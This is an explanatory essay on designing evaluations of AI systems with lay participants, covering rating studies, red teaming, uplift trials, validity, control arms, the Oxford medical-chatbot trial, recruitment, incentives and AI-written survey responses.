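# Evaluating AI systems with lay participants: study design and validity

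## What evaluation with lay participants is

In an evaluation with lay participants, people without professional training in the task, or in AI testing, use an AI system, try to make it fail, or judge its output. They may be students, patients, members of a particular community, or crowd workers who do small paid jobs online. Most AI testing involves no such people and relies instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program or another model can score. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that the biggest weakness of benchmarks is probably that they leave out how people interpret a system's output and act on it.

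A health chatbot will often name the condition when it is given a written case that lists every symptom. A person at home with a headache has no such list and may leave out the detail that matters. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier controlled studies in which language models were highly accurate on medical scenarios that researchers gave them directly. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level of people who had no model, a drop that benchmark scores could not have shown.

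The methods come mostly from other fields. The randomised trial comes from medicine, and its starting point is usually taken to be the British Medical Research Council's 1948 test of streptomycin against tuberculosis. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread from medicine into economics, the social sciences and research on human-computer interaction. Crowd rating comes from language research. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, in 2005, and computational linguists soon began buying labels from untrained workers and working out how many it takes to replace one label from an expert. Red teaming began in military exercises in which one side played the enemy. In computer security it became the practice of paying people to break into your own network, and AI developers copied it from there.

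### Four studies of one chatbot

The cheapest way to evaluate a health chatbot with lay participants is a rating study. The participants, called raters, read questions and the chatbot's answers and give one judgement per answer, but never talk to the chatbot themselves. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) reports a rating study in which five laypeople in India judged answers to 140 consumer health questions. They found helpful 60.6% of the answers from Flan-PaLM, a general language model; 80.3% of those from Med-PaLM, a version adapted to medicine; and 91.1% of those from clinicians.

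Those figures are evidence of how readers like these five judge the answers, but not of whether the answers are correct. Clinicians who read the same answers found incorrect or inappropriate content in 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's and 18.7% of Med-PaLM's. With 140 questions, that difference could be due to chance, so the error rate seems to have stayed about the same while rated helpfulness rose by almost 20 points. The lay raters may still have noticed a real improvement, since the clinicians also found that the share of answers omitting important information fell from 47.6% to 15.3%.

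In red teaming, the participant talks to the chatbot and tries to get it to give an answer it should not, such as dangerous advice or agreement with a racial stereotype. Researchers record the attempts, the conversations and a verdict on each. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), written for the US standards agency NIST, assigns the verdict to trained assessors rather than to the attackers. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible under certain conditions, but it is very little evidence of how often the failure happens. If 50 people elicit 30 harmful answers in an afternoon, the count depends on how hard they tried and what they thought of trying, and the rate in ordinary use could be one conversation in a hundred or one in a million. Most of the participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*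 (2026) treated the work as an open-ended search for as many bad outputs as possible, which makes the count even harder to interpret. The paper recommends scenarios built around the needs of a specific community and the setting where its members would encounter the system.

In a user study, people use the chatbot for an ordinary purpose, without instructions to attack it, and researchers keep the conversations and ask questions afterwards. When the setting is close to real use, this is usually called field testing. Sayres and colleagues recruited 130 US adults, none of them health professionals, who each brought a health question of their own and spent at least three minutes with each of two chatbots, in random order. One chatbot was an off-the-shelf model, and the researchers had tuned the other to ask clarifying questions. Participants were more satisfied with the questioning chatbot on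 five of six measures, including helpfulness and fit to their situation, and had longer conversations with it (4.5 turns on average against 3.7). However, they showed no clear preference for which chatbot they would want for a future topic. The researchers measured participants' experience and behaviour, but not whether they came away better informed or healthier.

To find that out, the developer needs an uplift study, which Paskov and colleagues define as a measurement, by randomised trial or a similar method, of how far access to an AI system changes human performance. Some participants get the chatbot and others do not. Everyone reads the same case and decides whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home, and the researchers count correct decisions. The task can also be practical, as in a trial that the research group Active Site ran with novices in a biology laboratory.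 The result of such a study supports the causal claim that access to this model version changed these people's success rate on this task by a given number of percentage points. Paskov and colleagues concede that "uplift" is too optimistic a word, because some of these studies find no improvement.

### Why use lay people, and what is lost

The first reason to use lay participants is that they resemble the system's users. In an early round of interviews, Sayres and colleagues tested a chatbot that scattered its clarifying questions through long answers. Only one participant in ten answered the questions directly. Some had not noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. A physician reviewing the transcripts might have approved of every question without noticing that few participants answered them directly.

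Lay people may also notice harms that specialists miss. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had 262 consumers, 11 physicians and 9 health equity experts look for bias in the answers of Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Med-PaLM. Based on the majority verdict for each answer, the consumers reported more bias than either expert group. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers bring a wider range of experience, but also that they may flag an answer out of caution when they lack the knowledge to judge it. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The experts also missed bias in an answer that repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, which only one rater in five in each expert group caught.

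Medical red teaming has relied heavily on specialists. *MedRiskEval* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which 80 clinicians, trainees and engineers probed two models with 376 cases, and criticises the exercise for taking only the expert's point of view. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues argue for also consulting people outside the organisation that builds a system, because this can reveal unanticipated uses, as well as possible harms before the system is released.

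Lay participants are also easier to find than experts. For the study by Pfohl and colleagues, a survey company supplied the 262 consumers, whose mix of ages and ethnic groups matched the US population. The 11 physicians had to rate a median of 344 items each. A large pool reduces the influence of any one rater's habits and allows comparisons between groups of raters. In this study, younger consumers reported more bias than older ones.

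The most obvious drawback of using lay participants is that they lack subject knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug won't notice a wrong one in a fluent paragraph.

Less obviously, lay participants may also lack practice with the tool. In the user study by Sayres and colleagues, 43% of participants used chatbots at least several times a week and 15% had never used one. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A result from beginners therefore describes how the model performs when beginners use it, and may soon be out of date.

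Lay raters can also be less consistent than experts. In the bias study, consumers agreed with one another less than the experts did on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. However, alpha was generally poor in the expert groups too.

### Randomisation, control arms and confidence intervals

Randomisation means assigning the chatbot to participants by chance. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot would tend to be more skilled with technology or more motivated, and researchers would mistake the effects of that skill or motivation for effects of the chatbot. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and these differences tend to be smaller when the groups are larger.

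Each group formed by the draw is called an arm, and the control arm is the one used for comparison. The meaning of the result depends on what people in the control arm receive. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had variously allowed their control arms basic web search, other software or human experts. A chatbot may help people more than having no aid, but no more than a search engine would. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, so researchers need to specify what even "web search only" includes.

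A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty chance leaves in a result. The equity experts in the bias study found bias in 3.0% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary health questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0% to 4.1%. For questions written to provoke bias, the figure was 12.6%, with an interval from 10.8% to 14.1%. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The two intervals here are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the intervals account only for chance. If all the experts had been too lenient, both figures would be too low and the intervals would be just as narrow.

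### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements or different raters agree. In the Med-PaLM study, only one layperson judged each answer, so there is no way to tell how often a second would have agreed. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, which reports the study, lists this among its limitations.

Validity is how far a result supports the claim drawn from it. Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides validity into four kinds, following a 2002 textbook by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

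Construct validity concerns whether a study manipulates and measures the things named in its claim. In the user study, the questioning chatbot also had a different screen layout, with answers in a separate column, so the data don't fully support the claim that "people prefer a chatbot that asks questions." Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the two changes together.

Internal validity concerns whether access to the AI caused the difference between the arms. Dropout can undermine it. In a control arm of 100 people, for example, half might solve a health case 60% of the time and half 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. If the chatbot raises everyone's chances by 10 percentage points, the other arm averages 50%. But if 25 of the weaker people in the control arm get discouraged and leave, the remaining 75 average about 47%, and the measured benefit shrinks from 10 points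 to 3. Kelly and colleagues use this kind of dropout as an example but say that it inflates the apparent effect of AI, which seems to be a slip, because a stronger control arm makes the AI look worse.

External validity concerns which other people, tasks and settings a result holds for. A chatbot test on an online panel lacks external validity if the team uses it to recommend the chatbot to a clinic for the very old. Kelly and colleagues point out that people recruited from such platforms are unusually comfortable with technology, and in the panel sample of Sayres and colleagues, 73% felt extremely confident using phone apps on their own.

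Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the researchers' conclusions. Kelly and colleagues give a study with 30 people per arm as an example of one that is too small. If 60% of the chatbot arm and 50% of the control arm decided correctly, the estimated benefit would be 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15 points of harm to 35 points of benefit. A study this imprecise can't show that the chatbot has no effect. Uplift studies are often not much bigger. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and two arms of 55 would still leave a margin of about 19 points either way. A margin of 5 points would take about 750 people per arm.

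## Choosing the question, the comparison and the outcome

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't fix a vague question. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) complain that medical researchers often start from a vague question, apply sophisticated statistics and get a precise figure that doesn't clearly bear on any decision. "Is this model safe?" and "Is this model useful?" are similarly vague because they don't specify who uses the model, what they use it for, or what they would do without it.

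### From a question to an estimand

Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. In an evaluation with lay participants, researchers can define it by fixing five things: the population, the model version, the comparison, the outcome and the time allowed. Doctors frame their questions with a similar list called PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome), and a longer version adds time and setting. For a health chatbot, the estimand might be:

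> The study compares UK adults without medical training who have version X of the chatbot with those who use whatever they would normally use at home. It measures the difference between the two groups in the percentage who choose the right level of care for a written case within 20 minutes.

Results from one population can be a poor guide to another. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians gained no significant benefit from a model that did well on its own. The cases also differed, so the difference in results can't be attributed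 entirely to training, but nobody could have predicted one result from the other.

Researchers need to settle the estimand before they design the study. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of an international guideline on drug trials, tells companies to start from the decision, define the estimand, and only then choose the data and the analysis. Choosing the data or analysis first risks what *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls target substitution, quietly replacing the hard question with an easier one. That paper is about statistical analyses produced by AI, but a developer does much the same by answering "is this chatbot safe for patients?" with a score on a medical exam.

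Participants also don't always follow the protocol. Suppose a clinic offers a chatbot to 100 patients, only 60 use it, and using it would raise anyone's chance of a right decision by 10 percentage points. The effect of offering the chatbot is 6 points, and the effect if everyone had used it is 10. Hernán and colleagues call these the effect of assignment and the per-protocol effect. The 6 is a correct estimate of the effect of assignment, though people often describe it as biased towards zero. The clinic needs this figure because its future patients will probably ignore the chatbot about as often, while someone worried about determined misuse needs the 10. Researchers can't get the 10 by comparing the 60 users with the control arm, because those users selected themselves.

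To estimate a per-protocol effect, researchers have to define what counts as following the protocol. In Hernán and colleagues' drug example, the protocol allows patients to stop treatment because of serious side effects, so a patient who does this has still followed it, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. A chatbot trial similarly needs a rule for whether a participant who gives up after three useless answers has followed the protocol.

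### The Oxford study of medical decisions

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured something close to the estimand above. Their trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one about a 20-year-old student who gets a crippling headache on a night out. It includes an important detail (it hurts to look down) and some distractions (he drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams). Participants had to name the likely condition and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. A team of physicians had agreed unanimously on the right answers, which in this case were that the student had bleeding around the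 brain and needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms. In three of them, participants had to consult a general-purpose language model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once. In the control arm, they used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the participant. The figures below come from VentureBeat and from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

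| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants with a model | 60.7% | not reported there |
| People with a model | at most 34.5% | about 43% |
| Control arm | 47.0% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot named a relevant condition at least 12.5 percentage points less often than people without one, and were no better at choosing what to do.

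The conversations show that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. Given the written scenario directly, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, but it did so in 65.7% of conversations with participants, a drop of about 29 points. No more than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, a further drop of at least 31 points.

Part of the early loss came from what people left out. One participant with a gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pain after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The later loss came from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. According to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the models offered 2.2 possible conditions on average and participants adopted about 1.3, of which about a third were correct. The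 models were also part of the problem. GPT-4o treated nearly identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and as a minor headache in another.

The researchers also checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA than people using them scored in the trial, and some benchmark scores above 80% corresponded to user scores below 20%.

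The simulated participants were a language model told to play a patient, use plain language and short messages, and avoid medical knowledge or invented symptoms. They named the condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 points more often than real people using chatbots. Compared with the control arm's 47.0%, that rate would have made chatbots appear to improve people's success by almost 14 points, when real people did worse with chatbots than without them. Simulated patients probably pass on more of the scenario than people do and are better at picking the right suggestion out of a long reply.

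Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the high score of the models "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. She seems to be right, since the model that scored 94.9% was given a doctor's summary, which patients don't usually have. This is a reason to include patients in the test, but it also means that the gap doesn't only measure how badly people use chatbots.

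The trial has other limits. Participants were acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it differently. The researchers used the models without the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that a consumer app would have. They also tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three models are now old, but one of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that tests of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

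*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. The test used written cases, so it can't show whether accuracy still drops as much when people use the system themselves.

### Choosing the control condition

The Oxford result is relative to people's usual sources, and a different control arm could have produced a different result. The figures in this table are invented, with 50% of people who use a new chatbot choosing the right level of care.

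| Control arm | Success in control arm | Effect of the new chatbot | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25% | +25 points | Is it better than unaided judgement? |
| Internet search | 45% | +5 points | Does it add to what people can already look up? |
| Older model | 47% | +3 points | Is the new version an improvement? |
| Human expert | 80% | −30 points | Could it replace a professional? |

A developer could truthfully advertise the 25 points while a critic truthfully cited the 30. It helps to state explicitly what technology or way of working the AI displaces, as interviewees recommended to Paskov and colleagues. One interviewee gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete before they had AI assistants.

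In a study of misuse, internet search is normally a better control than no tool. If the control group had no tool, a model would look dangerous for repeating what is already on the first page of search results.

Letting people use their usual sources, as Bean and colleagues did, is more realistic than limiting them to search, but those sources change over time. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. If a third of a control arm consulted an equally good chatbot, a true difference of 12 points between using one and not using one would be measured as 8. The study would then be estimating the effect of giving everyone a chatbot in a population where many people already use one. This wouldn't be contamination, because the protocol allowed it.

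An older model is a sensible control for deciding whether to replace one version with the next, but a bad one for deciding whether either should be available. Suppose people succeed at some harmful task 10% of the time without AI, and each new version adds 4 points. Every comparison with the previous version looks reassuring, but after five versions the success rate is 30%. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by keeping a control arm without AI, or at least reporting the success rate in each arm as well as the difference.

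Comparison with a human expert is the least common in the studies here, and the easiest to assume has been made when it hasn't. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, concludes that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". She may well be right, but no arm of the trial had participants consult a physician. The doctors who set the correct answers read the complete scenarios and didn't have to get the details from a participant by text message. Indirect evidence suggests that doctors are good at getting details from patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. Those patients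 were actually ill and had a letter from another doctor, so the comparison with the Oxford participants is loose.

A trial meant to show that a chatbot is *no worse* than a nurse can falsely succeed if it is run carelessly. When participants in one arm ignore the chatbot and those in the other ignore the nurse, the two arms become more alike. In an ordinary trial that makes a benefit harder to find, but here it makes the chatbot more likely to pass. The FDA guideline warns of the same problem in drug trials, where patients who stop their assigned treatment can make two drugs look equivalent.

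### Choosing the outcome

The choice of outcome can change how models rank, even on the same scenarios. Of the three models that Bean and colleagues tested without participants, Llama 3 was the best at naming a relevant condition (99.2%) but the worst at recommending the right action (48.8%). GPT-4o was the best at recommending an action (64.7%). The right action matters more than the name of the disease to a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance.

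A single percentage for "right action" can hide whether a chatbot recommends too much care or too little. If half of the cases are emergencies and half need only rest, a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital is right 50% of the time, and so is one that tells everyone to stay at home, though the harms would be very different. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error in the test that *CARE-Bench* cites, recommending too much care in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases and too little in the emergencies. It is better to report the two error rates separately, and to decide beforehand how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable to catch one more emergency.

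Researchers also have to choose how to express the difference between the arms. In the rheumatology trial, success rates of 77.5% and 32.4% amount to a gain of 45 percentage points, or a rate 2.4 times as high. The researchers also report an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0. This compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures), but a hasty reader could take it to mean "seven times as likely". Percentage points are hard to misread. Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers also decide, before the analysis, the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

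**End success and milestones.** Few participants may finish a long task, so a study that measures only completion can miss help at individual steps. Suppose a task has five steps and a novice has a 70% chance of getting through each. About 17% of novices will complete it. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the completion rate rises only to about 22%. A trial would need about 1,050 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the improvement at the step itself would take only about 60 per arm, if everyone attempted that step. This is a good reason to record milestones as well as end success, as Active Site did in its biology trial.

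However, not everyone will attempt every step. If the model helps weaker participants get through the early steps, the model arm will have more of them at the later steps, and the model may appear to make people worse at those steps. One remedy is to count participants who never reached a step as not having passed it. Another is to give all participants a finished version of the previous steps, so that everyone starts each step from the same point, but this no longer measures the task as a whole.

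Reporting only the milestones can also overstate a model's danger or benefit. If one of the five steps has only a 2% chance of success, a model that raises each of the other four from 70% to 90% will look impressive on most milestones, but the completion rate will rise only from about 0.5% to 1.3%. Choosing the most favourable milestone after seeing the data is even more misleading, so the study plan should include the list of milestones.

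**Performance and opinion.** Participants' reports of whether a chatbot helped are easy to collect, and they are the right outcome if the question is whether people found it pleasant or would use it again. They are weak evidence that it improved performance. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text without improving the skill the study is meant to measure. Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, and may rate it according to what they expected of it. An assessor who doesn't know which group a participant was in can at least check whether the participant's decision was correct.

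A study has to limit what participants try, or it would be impossible to run and score. But a harm can usually come about by several routes. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. If there are ten routes and the model helps with only one, a study that tests one route at random will miss it nine times out of ten, however many people take part. A positive result is more informative, because help with a single route may be enough to cause concern.

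Fixing the route also prevents a model from helping people by pointing them to an easier one. Researchers can let participants choose their route, but then they have to score very different attempts on a common scale, with few people on each route. The same caution applies to reassuring results about ordinary use. A chatbot that did well on the Oxford scenarios might still give dangerous advice about combining two medicines, which the trial didn't test.

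### Time allowed and practice

A model's measured effect depends on when researchers measure the outcome. Suppose that 40% of people with a chatbot have solved a problem after one hour, compared with 20% of people with a search engine, and that after a week the figures are 75% and 70%. The chatbot's effect is 20 percentage points after an hour but only 5 after a week, so it mostly helps people solve the problem sooner. The first hour matters for someone with a sudden headache, while an attacker who is in no hurry can wait a week. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers often publish results without stating whether participants had a day or a week.

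One of the interviewees thought that people often confuse two questions: how well people can use a model now, and how well they could use it after a few years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on the second.

A model's average effect can change substantially as more of its users become practised. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points for practised users and nothing for beginners. If 10% of the population is practised, the average effect is 2 points, and a developer might conclude that the model makes little difference. If 60% become practised, the average effect of the same model rises to 12 points.

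Researchers can get some evidence about practised users today by recruiting experienced people, by training some of the participants, or by balancing experience across both arms and reporting the effect at each level. These methods can't replace waiting for more people to become practised. People who are already skilled with AI chose to become so, and they may learn faster than those who take it up later. A few hours of training is also not the same as years of use.

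With practice, users may end up scoring below or above what the model scores alone. In the Oxford study, people using a model scored 34.5% on naming a condition, while the model alone scored about 95%. Patients might never close that gap, because they may not learn which symptoms a doctor would have written down. On other tasks, a skilled person may do better with a model than the model does alone. The result with today's users is the relevant one for a decision about benefits, such as whether a clinic should offer the chatbot this year. But a small effect among beginners gives little reassurance about a decision that is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model indefinitely and users may improve with practice.

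## Recruiting, paying and protecting participants

An estimand specifies a population, but researchers can test only the people they can find and persuade to take part. A team that wants to know how well a health chatbot serves UK adults can recruit several hundred of them online within days. Those participants will have a decent internet connection, some free time and a willingness to complete surveys, so the team has to argue that the result also holds for UK adults who don't.

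### Where participants come from

| Source | Cost | Who is missing | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel | An hourly wage and the platform's fee | People who are rarely online | How people at ease with online tools do on a short task |
| Students | Low, sometimes only course credit | Most older people and those without higher education | How educated beginners do |
| Community organisation | Little per person, but months of staff time | People outside the organisation and its less active members | What goes wrong for this community |
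| Open public call | Little per person, but a lot of sorting afterwards | People who never hear of it or don't care | That a failure is possible, but not how common it is |

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid members of Prolific, one of the larger online panels, £9 to £10 an hour for the experiments in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Prolific's members aren't a cross-section of the public. A methods note in *Using chills-inducing music to augment self-transcendence, emotional breakthrough, and psychological insight*, a meditation study, uses 2018 data to describe the panel as concentrated in the UK and US, with women, younger people and educated people overrepresented. Places also tend to go to whoever is online when a study opens, so a study that opens on a Tuesday morning will probably miss many people with daytime jobs.

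Community organisations can reach people who are scarce in survey panels. A panel sample of 1,000 UK adults would probably include only one or two native speakers of Somali, while a community centre might bring in 20. But the centre's staff will tend to invite the members they know best, who may be more confident than the rest. Open calls attract enthusiasts and critics of AI. This matters less when the aim is to find failures, as in public red-teaming events, than when it is to measure how often they occur.

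### Reweighting

Researchers who know how their sample differs from the target population can partly correct for the difference by reweighting, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose 200 people test a chatbot, and 160 of them (80%) are under 35, although only 30% of the intended users are. The chatbot fails 16 of the 160 younger people (10%) and 12 of the 40 older people (30%).

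- Raw failure rate: 28 out of 200, or 14%
- Reweighted failure rate: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%

Reweighting counts each older participant as 3.5 people and each younger one as 0.375. This makes the estimate less precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, compared with about 5 for the raw rate, because the 40 older participants now determine 70% of the result. If the team had recruited 140 older and 60 younger people, the margin would have been about 6 points.

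Reweighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the study. If nobody over 75 took part, researchers have no failure rate to weight for that group. Reweighting also fails when the participants from a group differ from the members who stayed away. Older people who join an online panel are probably better with computers than others of their age. If the chatbot fails 30% of them but 50% of older people who would never join, and older users are split evenly between the two, the true overall failure rate is 31%, not the weighted estimate of 24%. The weights correct for age but not for computer skills. Researchers can add a weight for computer skills only if they measured those skills and know how common they are among the intended users.

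### Stand-ins for malicious actors

Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were meant, at least in part, to show what an attacker could do with a model. Researchers can't recruit attackers, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers. Statistical weighting can't make these participants representative of attackers. Researchers sometimes make a similar substitution to save money, as when one interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers charge too much for their time.

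Participants who stand in for attackers can bias a study's results in either direction. A student who takes part for a day may stop when the task gets tedious, while a determined attacker might persist for months and pay for help, so the study may understate the danger. But the student may also be better educated than most people who want to cause harm, and so better at telling good advice from bad, which may lead the study to overstate the danger. Without data on attackers, it is hard to say which error is larger.

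Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten complete beginners for the pilot trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). All ten were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and people hired by a nuclear weapons laboratory are an unusual sample of possible attackers. A study like this can show only how much people with a particular background gained, given how hard and how long they tried. A large gain would still be worrying, but a small one is weak evidence about how much someone more determined would gain.

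Readers can only make such allowances if they know who took part. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. Under this standard, developers who compare a model with people should describe those people, how they recruited them and how they got them to perform.

### Pay and effort

How participants are paid affects how hard they try. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 for a summary they expected to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who pastes the task into a chatbot and finishes in one minute earns $60 an hour. Raising the fee doesn't remove this incentive, because a worker who finishes in one minute still earns four times as much per hour as one who takes four minutes.

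A bonus for good work gives people a reason to slow down, but it has to be surprisingly large. Suppose another 20 minutes on a health case would raise a participant's chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If her time is worth £10 an hour, those 20 minutes cost her £3.33. With a £5 bonus for a correct answer, the extra time earns her only £1 on average, and she would need a bonus of almost £17 to break even. Many people try hard for other reasons, but a small bonus is unlikely to reproduce the motivation of someone with a real illness, let alone that of an attacker.

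Bonuses also encourage people to produce whatever earns the bonus. Raters who earn more for agreeing with the majority have a reason to guess the majority's view instead of giving their own. Paskov and colleagues point out that in a randomised trial, a bonus for success can tempt participants in the control arm to cheat by using AI.

### Skill with AI

Researchers usually measure participants' skill with AI by asking how often they use it. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* surveyed 677 people on Prolific, admitting only those who reported using generative AI several times a week. But someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without learning to question its answers. People who want the work may also guess which answer will get them in. A short practice task would be a better measure, with points for supplying the relevant details and for noticing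 a planted error. However, it takes time and gives everyone some practice.

People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues mentioned several ways to handle differences in participants' skill. Researchers can filter for skill during recruitment, train everyone, adjust for skill in the analysis, or stratify, which means randomising practised and unpractised people separately so that both arms get the same mix. These choices can lead to very different results. Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate of practised users by 25 percentage points and that of others by 5, and 20% of the target population is practised. The average gain in that population is 9 points, but a study that recruits only practised users would estimate a gain of about 25.

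- A study that admits only practised users will find an effect of about 25 points. This is the right figure for a claim about practised users, but far too high for the population as a whole.
- A study that takes people as they come will find about 9 points, which is the average effect in today's population.
- A study that first trains everyone for an hour might find 15 points. This describes people who have had that training, so it is useful to a clinic that will offer the training and misleading for one that won't.
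- A stratified study can report the 25 and the 5 separately, and readers can combine them for whatever population they have in mind.

Stratifying seems the best choice when the team can afford it. But if only 40 of 200 participants are practised, each arm has 20 of them, and the 25-point estimate has a margin of error of about 30 points. It would be better to recruit 100 practised and 100 unpractised people and reweight the results to get the population average. Adjusting afterwards is cheaper, but it depends on how well skill was measured and can't make up for a lack of practised people in the sample.

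### Bots and AI-written answers

Participants recruited online may use a language model to produce their answers. In June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They applied it to 46 new summaries of medical abstracts from Mechanical Turk, and estimated that workers had used a language model for between 33% and 46% of them. With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%. In July, the team estimated the share at about a third in a study of 168 people on Prolific. Summarising abstracts is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so use may well have been lower in studies where people only clicked on a scale.

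Later figures for written answers are similar. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. His own experiment tested a different threat, an AI agent that completes whole surveys by itself. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch careless respondents.

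Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this doesn't show such agents are common. Completing a survey from a link is much easier than opening an account with a panel, building a credible history and avoiding the panel's fraud checks. They are right about this, although one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Two groups of researchers have since tried to count the agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool.

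In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests and also tried them on 211 people who took the survey in person. This matters because some of the tests were hard for humans. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, 19.6% on the Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. If every agent fails and 2.4% of people do, a failure rate of 41% implies that about 40% of the responses came from agents. The real share may be lower, because people who paste in answers can also fail. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance.

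Even a modest number of agents could distort an evaluation. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did much better than the real participants. If agents that performed as well as the simulated patients had made up a fifth of a chatbot arm, its success rate at naming a condition would have risen from about 34.5% to 40%.

Some apparent bots are people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman traced many suspicious answers to people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. He also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. A study of UK patients would be wrong to include such respondents.

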